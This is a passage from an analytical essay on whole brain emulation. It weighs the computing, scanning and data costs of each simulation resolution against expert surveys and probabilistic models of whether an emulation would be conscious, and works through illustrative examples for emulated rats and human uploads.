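A builder could also turn to expert opinion. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) about "digital minds", defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. Their median estimate of the probability that digital minds are possible in principle was 90 per cent. They rated brain simulations as the systems most likely to be capable of experience in principle, but expected the first digital minds to be AI systems based on machine learning.

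These figures are encouraging for someone who hopes to survive as an upload, but they provide little evidence about resolution. None of the survey's listed topics concerns how much biological detail a brain simulation would need. A participant who thought that only a molecule-by-molecule simulation would be conscious could have given the same 90 per cent as one who thought level 3 was enough. The figure doesn't measure credence in computational functionalism either, since someone who thinks that consciousness needs a computer with a brain-like physical structure could also answer that digital minds are possible. Because the survey covered only minds whose capacity for welfare is roughly human or higher, it doesn't bear on whether an emulated mouse could suffer.

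Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important, because they recruited largely through research groups and networks concerned with the subject. Like the theories, the 67 experts also provide less evidence than their number suggests. Many of them will have read the same arguments about replacing neurons and the same papers on workspaces and higher-order thoughts, so a builder who has already taken those arguments into account should give the experts' agreement little extra weight.

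## Count what finer resolution costs and what accuracy it buys

Neither the theories nor the experts can show that level 4 is enough, so someone planning an upload might ask for more detail. Whether that is sensible depends on what each extra level requires and whether it makes the emulation more like the brain it copies.

### The roadmap's estimates for a human brain

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to emulate a human brain in real time. They multiplied the number of quantities the software has to track by the number of arithmetic operations per update and the number of updates per second.

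| Level | What the software updates | Updates per second | Operations per second | Memory in terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10¹³ connections | 10² | 10¹⁵ | 50 |
| 4 | 10¹⁵ connections | 10³ | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 |
| 5 | 10¹⁵ compartments, with 10 variables each | 10⁴ | 10²² | 10,000 |
| 6 | 10¹⁸ concentrations | 10⁴ | 10²⁵ | 1 million |
| 7 | 10¹⁹ concentrations, now including proteins | 10⁴ | 10²⁶ | 10 million |
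| 8 | 10²⁰ states of proteins | 10⁴ | 10²⁷ | 100 million |
| 9 | 10²¹ states and locations of proteins | 10⁶ | 10³⁰ | 1 billion |
| 10 | 10²⁵ molecules | 10¹⁵ | 10⁴³ | 310 trillion |

The Level 6 estimate, for example, divides the brain into 10¹⁶ compartments and assumes that each holds about 100 metabolites and neurotransmitters, which makes 10¹⁸ concentrations. Updating one concentration takes about 10³ operations, and the software updates all of them 10⁴ times a second. The total is 10¹⁸ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²⁵ operations per second. At one byte per concentration, the emulation needs 10¹⁸ bytes of memory, or a million terabytes.

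For level 4, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations per update and 10³ updates a second. The same method gives 10¹⁹ operations a second, not the 10¹⁸ they printed. The printed figure would be right for 10¹⁴ connections. Zanichelli and colleagues report estimates of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in the human brain, so either figure is defensible. Level 5 has a similar slip, because its operations are stated per millisecond, which would make 10²¹, not the printed 10²². Sandberg and Bostrom call their estimates "quite debatable" and point out that a tenfold error moves their forecasts by only about five years.

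From level 4 to level 5, memory hardly grows, but the arithmetic grows by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on which of these figures one uses. Simulation at much finer levels is impractical. El Capitan, an American supercomputer that performs 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, would need about 180 million billion years to simulate one second of a brain at level 10.

Sandberg and Bostrom also forecast when a million dollars would buy enough processing. For level 4, they gave 2019 if prices followed the supercomputer trend and 2042 if they followed the trend for ordinary computers. For level 5, they gave 2033 and 2068. 2019 has passed and the price for level 4 is still far above a million dollars, judging by Zanichelli and colleagues' estimate that a leading supercomputer typically costs about $600 million.

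An upload would also need a simulated body and surroundings, which together would add less than a thousandth to the level 4 figure. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated about 10¹⁴ operations per second for a whole body and several times that for surroundings that would convince every sense.

### Computing power and memory today

Zanichelli and colleagues worked out two reference cases. In the one that needs less computation, each neuron is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which adds up its inputs in a total that leaks away over time, then fires and resets when the total crosses a threshold. In the more demanding case, each neuron has five compartments that follow the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, the standard description of how ion channels open and close to produce a spike. Its synapses also briefly strengthen or weaken with use.

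The case that needs less computation is a plain version of level 4. The other is a very coarse version of level 5, with five compartments per neuron where the roadmap allowed about 10,000. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition*, a 2026 forum post written with help from an AI model, estimates that a five-compartment emulation of the human brain needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, 98 per cent of them for synapses. That is about 700 times less than the roadmap's level 5, mainly because the emulation has far fewer compartments.

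Neither case includes neuromodulators, glia or long-term changes in synapses. An upload run this way could not form new memories, and Sandberg and Bostrom compare an emulation without synaptic change to a severely confused mind with amnesia. Both cases therefore underestimate the computation an upload would need.

These figures are easier to grasp as numbers of accelerators, the chips that do most of the world's AI computing. The usual unit is Nvidia's H100, which performs 67 trillion operations per second of the kind brain models need and has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. The table shows each estimate divided by those two numbers, assuming the chips always run at full speed.

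| Emulation of a human brain in real time | Operations per second | H100s for the arithmetic | H100s for the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 4, as printed | 10¹⁸ | 15,000 | 100,000 |
| Level 4, recalculated | 10¹⁹ | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| Five compartments per neuron | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 210,000 | 38,000 to 63,000 |
| Level 5, as printed | 10²² | 150 million | 125,000 |

A builder needs whichever number of chips is larger, so a level 4 emulation would take 100,000 to 150,000, about the size of the largest AI clusters of 2025. The post uses a forecast that the world will have about 40 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026. Running one brain at level 5, as the roadmap defined it, would take almost four times that many. If the lower figure of 10²¹ is right, it would still take 15 million.

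Programmers can reduce the arithmetic by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it, instead of thousands of times a second. With this and other savings, the post's author brings the five-compartment brain down to between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, and estimates that it would run on 10,000 to 40,000 H100s. Memory then sets the limit, because the state of the synapses takes up 3 to 5 petabytes. Even 3 petabytes would fill 37,500 H100s, so the low end of the range depends on compressing the synapses or using chips with more memory. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, expects a human emulation to need something like an entire data centre, and says it is probably a few decades away.

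Memory is the tighter constraint for smaller brains too. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ operations per second and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. One modern accelerator can do that arithmetic, but their example chip, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, holds only 288 gigabytes, so storing the model would take four to seven of them. Data transfer is also falling further behind processing. Every two years over the past two decades, peak processing speed has roughly tripled, while the speed at which chips can read their memory has grown by a factor of 1.6 and the speed of the links between chips by 1.4.

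### The largest simulations so far

Researchers have already run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. The table gives four of the largest simulations, all run on supercomputers. Yamazaki and colleagues modelled the human cerebellum, Lu and colleagues a whole human brain, and Kuriyama and colleagues the cortex of a mouse. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran the newest simulation, reported in *CerebroSim*, on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine.

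| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Model of a neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Point |
| Human brain, Lu and colleagues, 2024 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | Point |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Biophysical |
| Human brain, Feng and colleagues, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | Point |

The cerebellum simulation ran 578 times slower than real time. The brain simulation by Lu and colleagues ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often its neurons fired, so an hour of activity would have taken three to five days. Feng and colleagues report that their main run took about 2,900 seconds, but not how many seconds of brain activity it covered, so readers can't calculate its slowdown from the paper.

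The mouse cortex simulation gives some idea of how much computing power detail requires. It ran on 145,728 nodes (the separate computers that make up a supercomputer), with about 60 neurons on each. Feng and colleagues fitted almost 5 million neurons on each of their 18,432 LineShine nodes. The comparison is rough, because each LineShine node is much more powerful and the two models may have run at very different speeds.

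Feng and colleagues' brain model also ran far below its machine's advertised speed. It sustained 24.44 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly 1 per cent of the combined peak of the nodes they used, which is about 2.2 × 10¹⁸. Most of the work in a spiking network is fetching scattered data and sending tiny messages. The average message was 357 bytes, while the machine's links reach full speed only with messages of several thousand bytes. If other machines do no better, the numbers of H100s in the earlier table are far too low.

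None of the human-scale runs emulates a particular person. Feng and colleagues assigned neurons to small blocks of the brain according to the amount of grey matter in MRI scans, set the chance of a connection between two blocks from another kind of MRI, and drew the strength of each synapse at random. Their software regenerates a neuron's random connections from a short seed each time the neuron fires, so it doesn't have to store them. In a test on a small part of the brain, this cut memory use to about a fifth. An upload couldn't use this method, because it would have to keep the connections that a person's life had produced, which no seed can regenerate.

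The synapses in Feng and colleagues' model also never change. The roadmap's level 4 includes the changing state of synapses, so this simulation, the largest of a brain yet run, falls slightly short of that level. The team left synaptic change out because they judged the biological evidence too limited to set its parameters across a whole brain.

### What a scan costs at each level

Emulating a particular brain also requires scanning it, and finer scans take more storage. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that images of a human brain at 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). By one estimate, the world's total digital storage in 2025 is about 16 zettabytes. Compression has already shrunk such images 128-fold without harming the reconstruction of neurons, which would reduce a human brain scan to roughly 20 million terabytes.

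Mapping one neuron cost about $16,500 in the original worm project and about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the same research project, gives budgets of $1 billion for mapping a mouse brain and $100 billion for a human one. Those budgets allow about $14 per mouse neuron and $1.20 per human neuron, so costs have to fall much further to meet them.

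Proofreading, in which people check the computer's tracing of the neurons, used to be the most expensive step. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that proofreading would add $7 billion to $21 billion. An AI system called PATHFINDER has since made proofreading 84 times faster on high-quality images. If it did as well across a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost $80 million to $250 million, about the same as the imaging.

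These figures are for a wiring diagram, which is roughly what level 4 needs. Emulating the brain at finer levels also requires knowing which molecules are where, which electron microscopes don't show. The main alternative is expansion microscopy, in which researchers swell the tissue in a gel until an ordinary light microscope can resolve its synapses. They can then label particular proteins with fluorescent markers, currently four to six in one pass and up to about 20 if they stain the tissue repeatedly. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a prediction that the human genome codes for 406 ion channels and 1,543 receptors. Labeling 20 proteins would miss most of these, though many of them will matter little in any one cell.

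Each extra pass takes about as much microscope time as the first. The 2026 post estimates that one pass over a human brain would take 16,000 microscope-years, with faster equipment than anyone has yet combined with this method. Labelling 20 proteins at four per pass would take five passes, or 80,000 microscope-years. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that imaging a human brain in one year would produce 600 terabits of data a second in one colour and 18,000 in thirty.

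### The parameters nobody has measured

Even with unlimited computers and microscopes, the builder of a level 5 model would need numbers that no scan supplies, such as how many channels of each type are in each stretch of membrane and how quickly they open. A level 6 model also needs the rates of the chemical reactions. When builders lack a measurement, they use an average from other cells, often from another species, or adjust the number until the model's output looks right.

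A model tuned in this way can produce the right output with the wrong parameters. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters*, simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit that drives a rhythm in the stomachs of lobsters and crabs. They varied the strengths of the synapses and the properties of the cells, and found that very different combinations produced almost indistinguishable rhythms. A model tuned until its rhythm matched the animal's could easily have a wrong combination, and might then respond wrongly to a drug or a change in temperature.

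A more detailed model can be less accurate than a simple one. Suppose a point model leaves out a hundred small currents, each of which moves a neuron's voltage up or down by about 1 unit. Some of these movements cancel, so the point model is typically wrong by √100 × 1 = 10 units. A detailed model includes all hundred currents, but if its builders have to guess each current's effect and are typically off by 2 units, the model is typically wrong by √100 × 2 = 20 units. The extra detail helps only when the typical error in a guess is smaller than the current's effect.

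The example assumes that the errors are independent, but in a real model they may not be. Builders can make some of them cancel by tuning the whole model against recordings, but they rarely have enough recordings. Lu and colleagues tuned their simulated brain of 86 billion neurons to fMRI scans of a person looking at pictures, and its signals had a correlation of 0.75 with the real ones across the cortex. Each reading in those scans averages over a block of tissue 3 millimetres across. The match is evidence about the average activity of such blocks, but an enormous number of arrangements of neurons inside them would have matched just as well.

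Even in tiny animals, data are scarce. Since 1986, biologists have had a complete wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that accurately predicting its neural activity from recordings alone would take almost ten times as many recordings as exist. According to the summary of their project, the main barrier to better emulations is a lack of experimental data, not hardware or algorithms.

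The data for level 4 are easier to get than the data for finer levels, because a scan already contains some of them. Holler and colleagues (2021) recorded from pairs of connected neurons in slices of mouse cortex, then imaged the same synapses with an electron microscope. They found that larger synapses were reliably stronger, so a builder can estimate a synapse's strength from its picture. Researchers have no comparable way to infer a dendrite's ion channels from its shape.

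A theoretical study suggests that missing data on cell properties matter less if researchers can record from some of the neurons. In *Prediction of Neural Activity in Connectome-Constrained Recurrent Networks* (2025), Beiran and Litwin-Kumar created artificial networks with known behaviour, then gave a second network the same wiring but unknown cell properties and trained it to copy the first. Wiring alone often left the activity undetermined, but when they also trained the second network on recordings from a small subset of the neurons, it predicted the activity of the rest. This is encouraging for a mouse emulation, since researchers can record from mice before scanning them, but less so for a human upload, because electrodes can reach only a minute fraction of a human brain.

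### How much accuracy detail has bought

Studies have compared models at different resolutions for single neurons, patches of cortex and whole fly brains, with mixed results.

Sandberg and Bostrom reproduce Eugene Izhikevich's 2004 comparison of single-neuron models. Izhikevich listed the firing patterns that real neurons produce, such as bursts, and counted how many each model could imitate. The simplest integrate-and-fire model imitated 3 patterns and needed 5 operations per millisecond. The Hodgkin-Huxley model imitated 19 and needed 1,200. Izhikevich's own model, which tracks only two variables, imitated 21 and needed 13. So a model that needs little computation can imitate the spiking of a single compartment about as well as one that needs much more.

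Izhikevich's model has a smaller advantage than it appears to. Zanichelli and colleagues note that it can take hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond with the short time steps that accuracy requires. It also has no ion channels, so it can't predict what happens when a drug blocks one. The comparison ignored dendrites as well.

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) started from a detailed model of one large neuron from rat cortex, including its full tree of branches, or dendrites. They fed random input patterns to its many synapses, recorded when it fired, and trained artificial neural networks to predict the firing to the millisecond. A good match took a network of five to eight layers. When they removed the model's NMDA receptors, which let nearby inputs on a branch amplify one another, a network with one hidden layer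 was enough.

This is the best evidence that a point neuron leaves out something substantial, and it locates the missing part quite precisely, in the amplification within branches. But they copied a model rather than a living cell, so the result is only as good as that model. A network may also not need such a precise copy of each neuron. If thousands of neurons share a task, errors in the timing of each one's spikes may average out.

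In *Systematic Integration of Structural and Functional Data into Multi-scale Models of Mouse Primary Visual Cortex*, Billeh and colleagues (2020) compared two models of a patch of the mouse's visual cortex, each with about 230,000 neurons and identical wiring. One model gave the neurons at the centre of the patch realistic branches and ion channels, while the other represented every neuron as a point. They showed both models visual patterns, adjusted the connection strengths so that the neurons preferred edges and movements in particular directions, and compared the results with recordings from mice. The two models matched the recorded distribution of firing rates about equally well.

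This is some support for level 4. But Billeh and colleagues gave the detailed neurons passive dendrites, which carry signals without amplifying them. This left out the feature that made the neuron of Beniaguev and colleagues hard to copy, and a fair test of how much that feature matters to a network would have to include it. They also tuned each version separately, which can hide the effects of what a model lacks.

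*Uncovering Circuit Mechanisms of Current Sinks and Sources with Biophysical Simulations of Primary Visual Cortex* (Rimehaug et al., 2023), a later study of the same patch of cortex, compared the detailed model with electrical currents measured in the space around neurons. Moving synapses to different places on the dendrites changed the pattern of currents but hardly changed the firing rates. Point neurons have no dendrites, so a point model can get the firing right without accounting for the currents. This difference would be unimportant to someone who thinks consciousness depends on spikes, but it would matter to someone who follows McFadden in tying consciousness to the brain's electromagnetic field, even if that person believed software could reproduce the field's relevant properties.

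Coarse models have had a striking success with the fruit fly. In *A Drosophila Computational Brain Model Reveals Sensorimotor Processing* (2024), Shiu and colleagues simulated the brain of an adult fly, with more than 125,000 neurons, as a spiking network. They took the wiring from a scan and inferred each neuron's neurotransmitter from the images. Otherwise, every neuron followed the same rules, and they set only one number by hand, the effect of a single synapse. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. They also predicted which neurons would trigger movements of the mouthparts, and confirmed predictions by activating those neurons in living flies.

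Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) got similar results without simulating spikes. In *Connectome-Constrained Networks Predict Neural Activity Across the Fly Visual System*, they took the wiring of the fly's motion-detecting circuits, modeled each neuron with a simple voltage, and trained the unknown properties of the cells until the network could detect movement. The activity of its neurons agreed with the findings of 26 earlier experimental studies. Many neurons in this part of the fly don't fire spikes, so a model without spikes leaves out less than it would for a mouse.

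Both studies show that wiring explains more than many neuroscientists expected. They cover short reactions to a taste, a touch or a moving image, in circuits that evolution has fixed fairly tightly. Shiu and colleagues left out neuropeptides, small proteins that alter how circuits behave and partly distinguish a hungry fly from a full one. Their model neurons also stayed silent until stimulated. Nobody has shown that a model like this could reproduce a fly's behavior over a whole day, let alone a person's memories.

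These results suggest that a point model may be enough for a laboratory that wants to know which neurons take part in a reflex. The laboratory needs a model with compartments to learn how a dendrite combines its inputs or what an electrode in the tissue would pick up. Someone planning an upload can't narrow the requirement this way, because they have no single question to answer.

### Testing a coarse model against a fine one

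Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a general way to find out which details an emulation can do without. Researchers would build a "gold standard" model of a piece of brain at the finest resolution they could manage. They would then simplify it step by step, running each version on the same inputs, until the results changed noticeably. Any detail they had removed before that point would be irrelevant to whatever they had measured.

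Suppose researchers model a small piece of mouse cortex at level 6, tracking the concentration of every important chemical. They then replace the chemistry of each synapse with a three-variable rule. The simplified model passes if its spikes differ from the original's no more than the original's spikes differ between runs with different noise. The builders would learn from this test whether the brain has the scale separation that emulation depends on.

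Simulations that follow individual atoms usually cover at most a few millionths of a second, Zanichelli and colleagues report, while an ion channel can take thousandths of a second or longer to open. So for now, the standard for judging coarse models will be a less detailed model, at about level 5 or 6, with unmeasured parameters of its own. A coarse model could match the standard perfectly and share its errors, so researchers also have to compare both models with living tissue.

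Researchers also have to choose what to compare. The point model of the mouse's visual cortex would pass a test based on firing rates and fail one based on electrical currents. The period a test covers matters too. In ZAPBench, one of the most advanced tests of this kind, a model receives 10 seconds of recorded activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and has to predict the next 30 seconds. A model could do well on that test and still lack the changes in synapses and genes that store a memory, because they take hours or days. Zanichelli and colleagues want to add tests of behaviour in a simulated body, and tests in which researchers switch particular neurons on or off and see whether the model responds as the animal does.

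Even if a level 4 model passed all of these tests, they would show only that it preserves the brain's activity, not that it preserves experience. Nobody knows whether the gold standard is conscious either, and comparing a copy with a living mouse can show only whether the copy's spikes and behaviour match the animal's.

Passing a test counts for more with someone who accepts Chalmers's arguments about replacing neurons, because passing a wide range of tests is the only evidence that an emulation has the brain's dispositions. Tests in which researchers disturb the network give better evidence of these dispositions than tests that replay ordinary activity, since they show what the emulation would do beyond reproducing what the brain happened to do.

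Someone planning an upload can therefore learn more from a failed test than from a passed one. If a level 4 copy responds wrongly when researchers silence a group of neurons, the replacement arguments no longer support the claim that it is conscious. A failure is less reassuring for a laboratory that hopes its mouse model feels nothing, because a workspace or a model of attention might survive in an emulation that gets many of its spikes wrong.

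## Choose a level by weighing the theories, with a worked example

Builders have to choose a level even though no test can show them whether an emulation is conscious. A sensible method is to assign a probability to each possible answer about which level is enough, then weigh all the answers when choosing. Researchers have already done this for closely related questions.

### Earlier attempts to work with probabilities

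*Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) forecasts when whole brain emulation might arrive. The date depends on the level an emulation needs, which nobody knows, so the model draws the level at random in each of 100,000 simulated futures. The draws centre on level 5, detailed electrophysiology, because of the consensus at the 2007 workshop, and have a variance of one level. If they followed a bell curve centred exactly on level 5, level 4 would be enough in about 16 per cent of futures and level 6 in about 84 per cent. The model also draws a budget between a million and a billion dollars, a path for computer prices, and dates for progress in scanning and neuroscience.

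In about a fifth of these futures, computers never became good enough. When emulation arrived, it came before 2064 half the time and before 2040 only 2.4 per cent of the time. Sandberg advises treating the dates very cautiously, since the model mostly combines "the author's own guesses", but values it for making those guesses explicit. The draws concern the detail a working emulation needs, so they give no direct evidence about consciousness.

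*Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a system is conscious by combining 13 "stances". Some are scientific theories, such as global workspace theory, and others are looser views, such as that a system is probably conscious if dealing with it feels like dealing with a person. On every stance, the model starts with a probability of one in six that the system is conscious. Experts estimate how likely the system is to have each of 206 indicators, such as being made of carbon compounds or having an internal model of itself. An indicator raises the probability on a stance if, according to that stance, conscious systems have it more often than unconscious ones. The model then averages the 13 results, giving more weight to the stances that a panel of 13 consciousness researchers found more plausible.

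| System | Average probability | Range across the stances | Effect of the evidence on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 0.006 | Up to 0.03 | Multiplied by 0.05 |
| Language models of 2024 | 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.57 | Multiplied by 0.43 |
| Chickens | 0.49 | 0.20 to 0.82 | Multiplied by 4.6 |
| Humans | 0.85 | 0.60 to 0.96 | Multiplied by 28 |

Shiller and colleagues don't endorse the probabilities, because these depend heavily on the starting figure. If the model starts at 0.5, humans get a probability of 0.95. The team puts more trust in the ranking of the systems and in whether the evidence raises or lowers each one's probability. The data are thin in places, since two experts supplied the answers for chickens, and the research team supplied those for humans and ELIZA. The weights also mattered little, because the 13 researchers disagreed so much that counting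 all stances equally gave almost the same averages.

They name whole brain emulations as a future application. An emulation would probably score better than the 2024 language models on the stance based on overall resemblance to human information processing, which is one of the stances where those models did worst. But the stances describe theories in very general terms, so they would probably not separate a level 4 emulation from a level 5 one.

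Chandaria and colleagues use the five descriptions in their hierarchy, from behaviour to the loop between organism and environment. For each one, a user states a credence that it is the critical description, and the model estimates how likely the system is to have the organisation that theorists at that description require. The overall probability is the sum of the products:

P(conscious) = Σ P(description i is critical) × P(the system has what description i requires)

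Evidence for one description also affects the probability of the others. An animal that regulates its own body usually processes information in certain ways, so evidence for the finer organisation raises the probability of the coarser one. Evidence in the other direction is much weaker, because many systems that behave intelligently have no body to regulate. The fine organisation doesn't guarantee the coarse one. Patients with complete locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but can't move at all, are a counterexample. The illustrations therefore use a probability of 0.8 for each link.

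With equal credence in all five descriptions, a fly scores 0.913. It gets the maximum score for maintaining a living body, although it shows only four of the seven computational indicators. A language model scores 0.397 on a generous reading of the evidence and 0.005 on a sceptical one. Moving most of the credence to behaviour and computation raises the generous figure to 0.793, and moving it to the organism and its environment lowers it to 0.099. These indicator readings are made up to illustrate the model, so the results are not estimates for real flies or chatbots. They do show that the same evidence can support anything from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on how one reads it and which theories one favours.

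The figures are generous because the language model has nearly everything the first two descriptions require. It has almost nothing the others require, so the result is close to the user's credence in those two. Equal weights put 0.40 of the credence on them and give 0.397, while the coarse weighting puts 0.80 on them and gives 0.793. An accurate emulation on an ordinary computer would have much the same profile, with more secure evidence for the computation. For emulations, then, the calculation is mostly adding up credences in the theories that a particular design would satisfy.

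### Scan finely, then decide how finely to run

Builders choose a resolution twice, first for the scan and later for the software. A scan that can trace synapses destroys the brain, so builders cannot go back to record a protein that it missed. They can change the software's resolution later if the scan contains the data that a finer level needs.

People who work in biostasis, the preservation of bodies or brains in the hope of later revival, already have to decide how much detail to preserve. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) received answers from 22 of the 46 practitioners they invited. About four-fifths agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of connections between neurons and the strengths of synapses, and a similar share would accept traceable connections as convincing evidence that a brain's important information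 had survived. Only 43 per cent would accept molecular maps as convincing evidence. Yet McKenzie and colleagues report that most people in the field want to preserve as much molecular structure as possible, because nobody yet knows how much detail an emulation will need. That is their own summary rather than a survey result, and practitioners have an interest in the field's success. But even without relying on practitioners' views, someone who is 80 per cent sure that wiring is enough has a good reason to keep the molecules if there will be only one chance to do so.

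Neuroscientists outside the field are no more certain. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 of them for *What are memories made of?*, and 70.5 per cent agreed that long-term memories are maintained mainly by connections and synaptic strengths, but they reached no clear consensus on which features or scales are critical. Memory is also easier to study than consciousness, because experimenters can test whether an animal remembers.

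Every extra set of protein labels adds microscope time, so a project can't collect everything, but it can spend its money on data it can't collect later, including the scan and recordings of the living brain. A laboratory that shares a fine scan of an animal also lets others emulate that animal in more detail than the laboratory would have chosen.

Running an emulation is only partly reversible. If an emulation suffers at level 5, its builders can't undo that suffering. Moving a running upload from level 4 to level 5 is also awkward, because the software needs values for ion channels that the level 4 version never tracked. Restarting from the scan supplies those values but erases everything the upload has learned since. But a stored scan feels nothing on any of the theories, and it doesn't age. Someone whose brain has already been scanned therefore loses little if the builders take another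 decade to choose a level, provided the data survive.

### The credences and what they imply

The credences in this example are invented to show the method. The example groups theories by the least demanding emulation that would satisfy them, using the earlier comparison of what each theory requires. An undiscovered theory would also fall into one of these groups. Shiller and colleagues instead list stances by name, and they decided against adding an "Unknown Theory X" because they couldn't tell what it would predict.

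| What consciousness requires, according to the theories in the group | Credence |
|---|---|
| Software at level 3 or coarser | 0.20 |
| Software at level 4 | 0.25 |
| Software at level 5 | 0.10 |
| Software at level 6 | 0.05 |
| Special hardware, running software at level 4 or finer | 0.15 |
| Something that no emulation anyone could build would have | 0.25 |

The credences add up to 1. Spikes determine average firing rates, and each finer level keeps what the coarser ones represent, so an emulation that satisfies one software group also satisfies every less demanding one. An emulation at level 4 on an ordinary computer therefore has a 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45 chance of being conscious.

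| Emulation | Chance that it is conscious | Operations per second for a human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Level 3, ordinary computer | 0.20 | 10¹⁵ |
| Level 4, ordinary computer | 0.45 | 10¹⁸ |
| Level 5, ordinary computer | 0.55 | 10²² |
| Level 6, ordinary computer | 0.60 | 10²⁵ |
| Level 4, suitable hardware | 0.60 | 10¹⁸ |
| Level 6, suitable hardware | 0.75 | 10²⁵ |

Going from level 4 to level 6 adds 0.15 to the chance and, by the roadmap's figures, multiplies the computation by ten million. Suitable hardware at level 4 adds the same 0.15 without that increase, but each neuron needs its own circuit, and no single machine suits all the theories that make up the 0.15. If the 0.15 consists of 0.09 for theories about physical causal structure, 0.04 for electromagnetic fields and 0.02 for quantum events, a neuromorphic chip might satisfy only the first kind. The chance would then be 0.54, slightly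 less than at level 5 on an ordinary computer.

These figures also assume that the emulation is accurate, which is harder to achieve at finer levels because builders have to guess more parameters. If there is a 25 per cent chance that bad guesses distort a level 6 model's activity so badly that the model satisfies none of the theories, its chance of being conscious is 0.60 × 0.75 = 0.45. An accurate level 4 model has the same chance and needs a ten-millionth of the computation. It therefore makes sense to estimate how likely a level 6 model's chemistry is to be wrong before considering whether consciousness needs chemistry.

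The invented credences for the software groups add up to 0.60, the credence in computational functionalism that the earlier examples used. Three-quarters of that 0.60 is for theories that level 4 satisfies, which is about what one would expect if the theories that agree on level 4 amount to one or two independent sources of evidence. In Caviola and Saad's survey, the mean estimate of the probability that digital minds are possible in principle was 86 per cent, and the most common answer was 100 per cent. The example puts this probability at 0.75 at most, and a somewhat lower figure is reasonable because their sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously.

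### The rat model

Suppose a laboratory wants to replace some live experiments on epileptic seizures with runs of an emulated rat brain. The biggest jump in the table is between levels 3 and 4, where the chance that the model is conscious more than doubles. The laboratory should therefore check carefully whether averaged activity, at level 3, would be enough, as it might be for tracing a seizure from region to region. If the aim is to find which neurons start the seizure, the model has to represent spikes, which requires level 4. Most of the risk is already present at that level, and going to level 5 adds only 0.10 to the chance that the model is conscious.

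The chance that the model is conscious also limits how often the laboratory can run it, as with the emulated mouse. If a live rat certainly suffers in the experiment, and the model would suffer equally if conscious, then one live experiment causes as much expected suffering as five runs at level 3, about 2.2 at level 4 or about 1.7 at level 6.

Some theorists doubt that rats are conscious at all. The Digital Consciousness Model, for instance, gave chickens their lowest score on higher-order theory. If 0.05 of the credence at level 3 belongs to theories that require sophisticated self-monitoring for consciousness, the level 4 figure for a rat falls to 0.40 and the live rat's own chance of suffering falls to 0.95. The break-even number of runs is then 0.95 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.4, so these doubts hardly affect the comparison between the model and the animal.

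### The upload

A healthy person considering an upload can use the same table. By the reasoning of Agar's wager, the uploaded life must be worth more than the value of the life given up divided by the chance that the upload is conscious. At level 4, that is 2.2 times the life given up. The threshold falls to 1.7 times at level 6, or at level 4 on suitable hardware, and to 1.3 times at level 6 on suitable hardware, which is close to the 1.25 that Agar's own odds gave.

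The odds fall further if a conscious upload might not be the same person. McKenzie and colleagues found that 73 per cent of the practitioners they surveyed at least leaned towards seeing an ideal emulation as genuine revival. They also cite a survey of philosophers about a similar case, a teletransporter that destroys a traveller and builds a duplicate elsewhere. Forty per cent called this death and 35 per cent called it survival. A candidate who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a conscious upload would be the same person should halve every figure in the table. At level 4, the uploaded life would then have to be worth about 4.4 times the present one. If resolution makes no difference to identity, halving the figures doesn't change the order of the options, but it makes staying alive look better than all of them.

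A dying patient has so little to lose that even a chance of 0.20 could justify the upload. The sensible plan is then to scan as finely as possible and choose the level and hardware later. A scan that records only what level 4 needs would limit the patient's chance to 0.45 on ordinary computers, or 0.60 if suitable hardware becomes available. A scan that also records the chemistry would keep a 0.75 chance possible.

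### The same example for a sceptic

Someone impressed by the biological arguments might cut the four software credences to 0.05, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05, leave special hardware at 0.15, and give the remaining 0.60 to theories that no emulation would satisfy. The break-even figure is 1 divided by the chance that the emulation is conscious. It is how many runs of the rat model cause as much expected suffering as one live experiment, and also how many times better the uploaded life has to be to break even. With these credences, the results change as follows.

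| Emulation | First credences | Break-even | Sceptic's credences | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3, ordinary computer | 0.20 | 5.0 | 0.05 | 20 |
| Level 4, ordinary computer | 0.45 | 2.2 | 0.15 | 6.7 |
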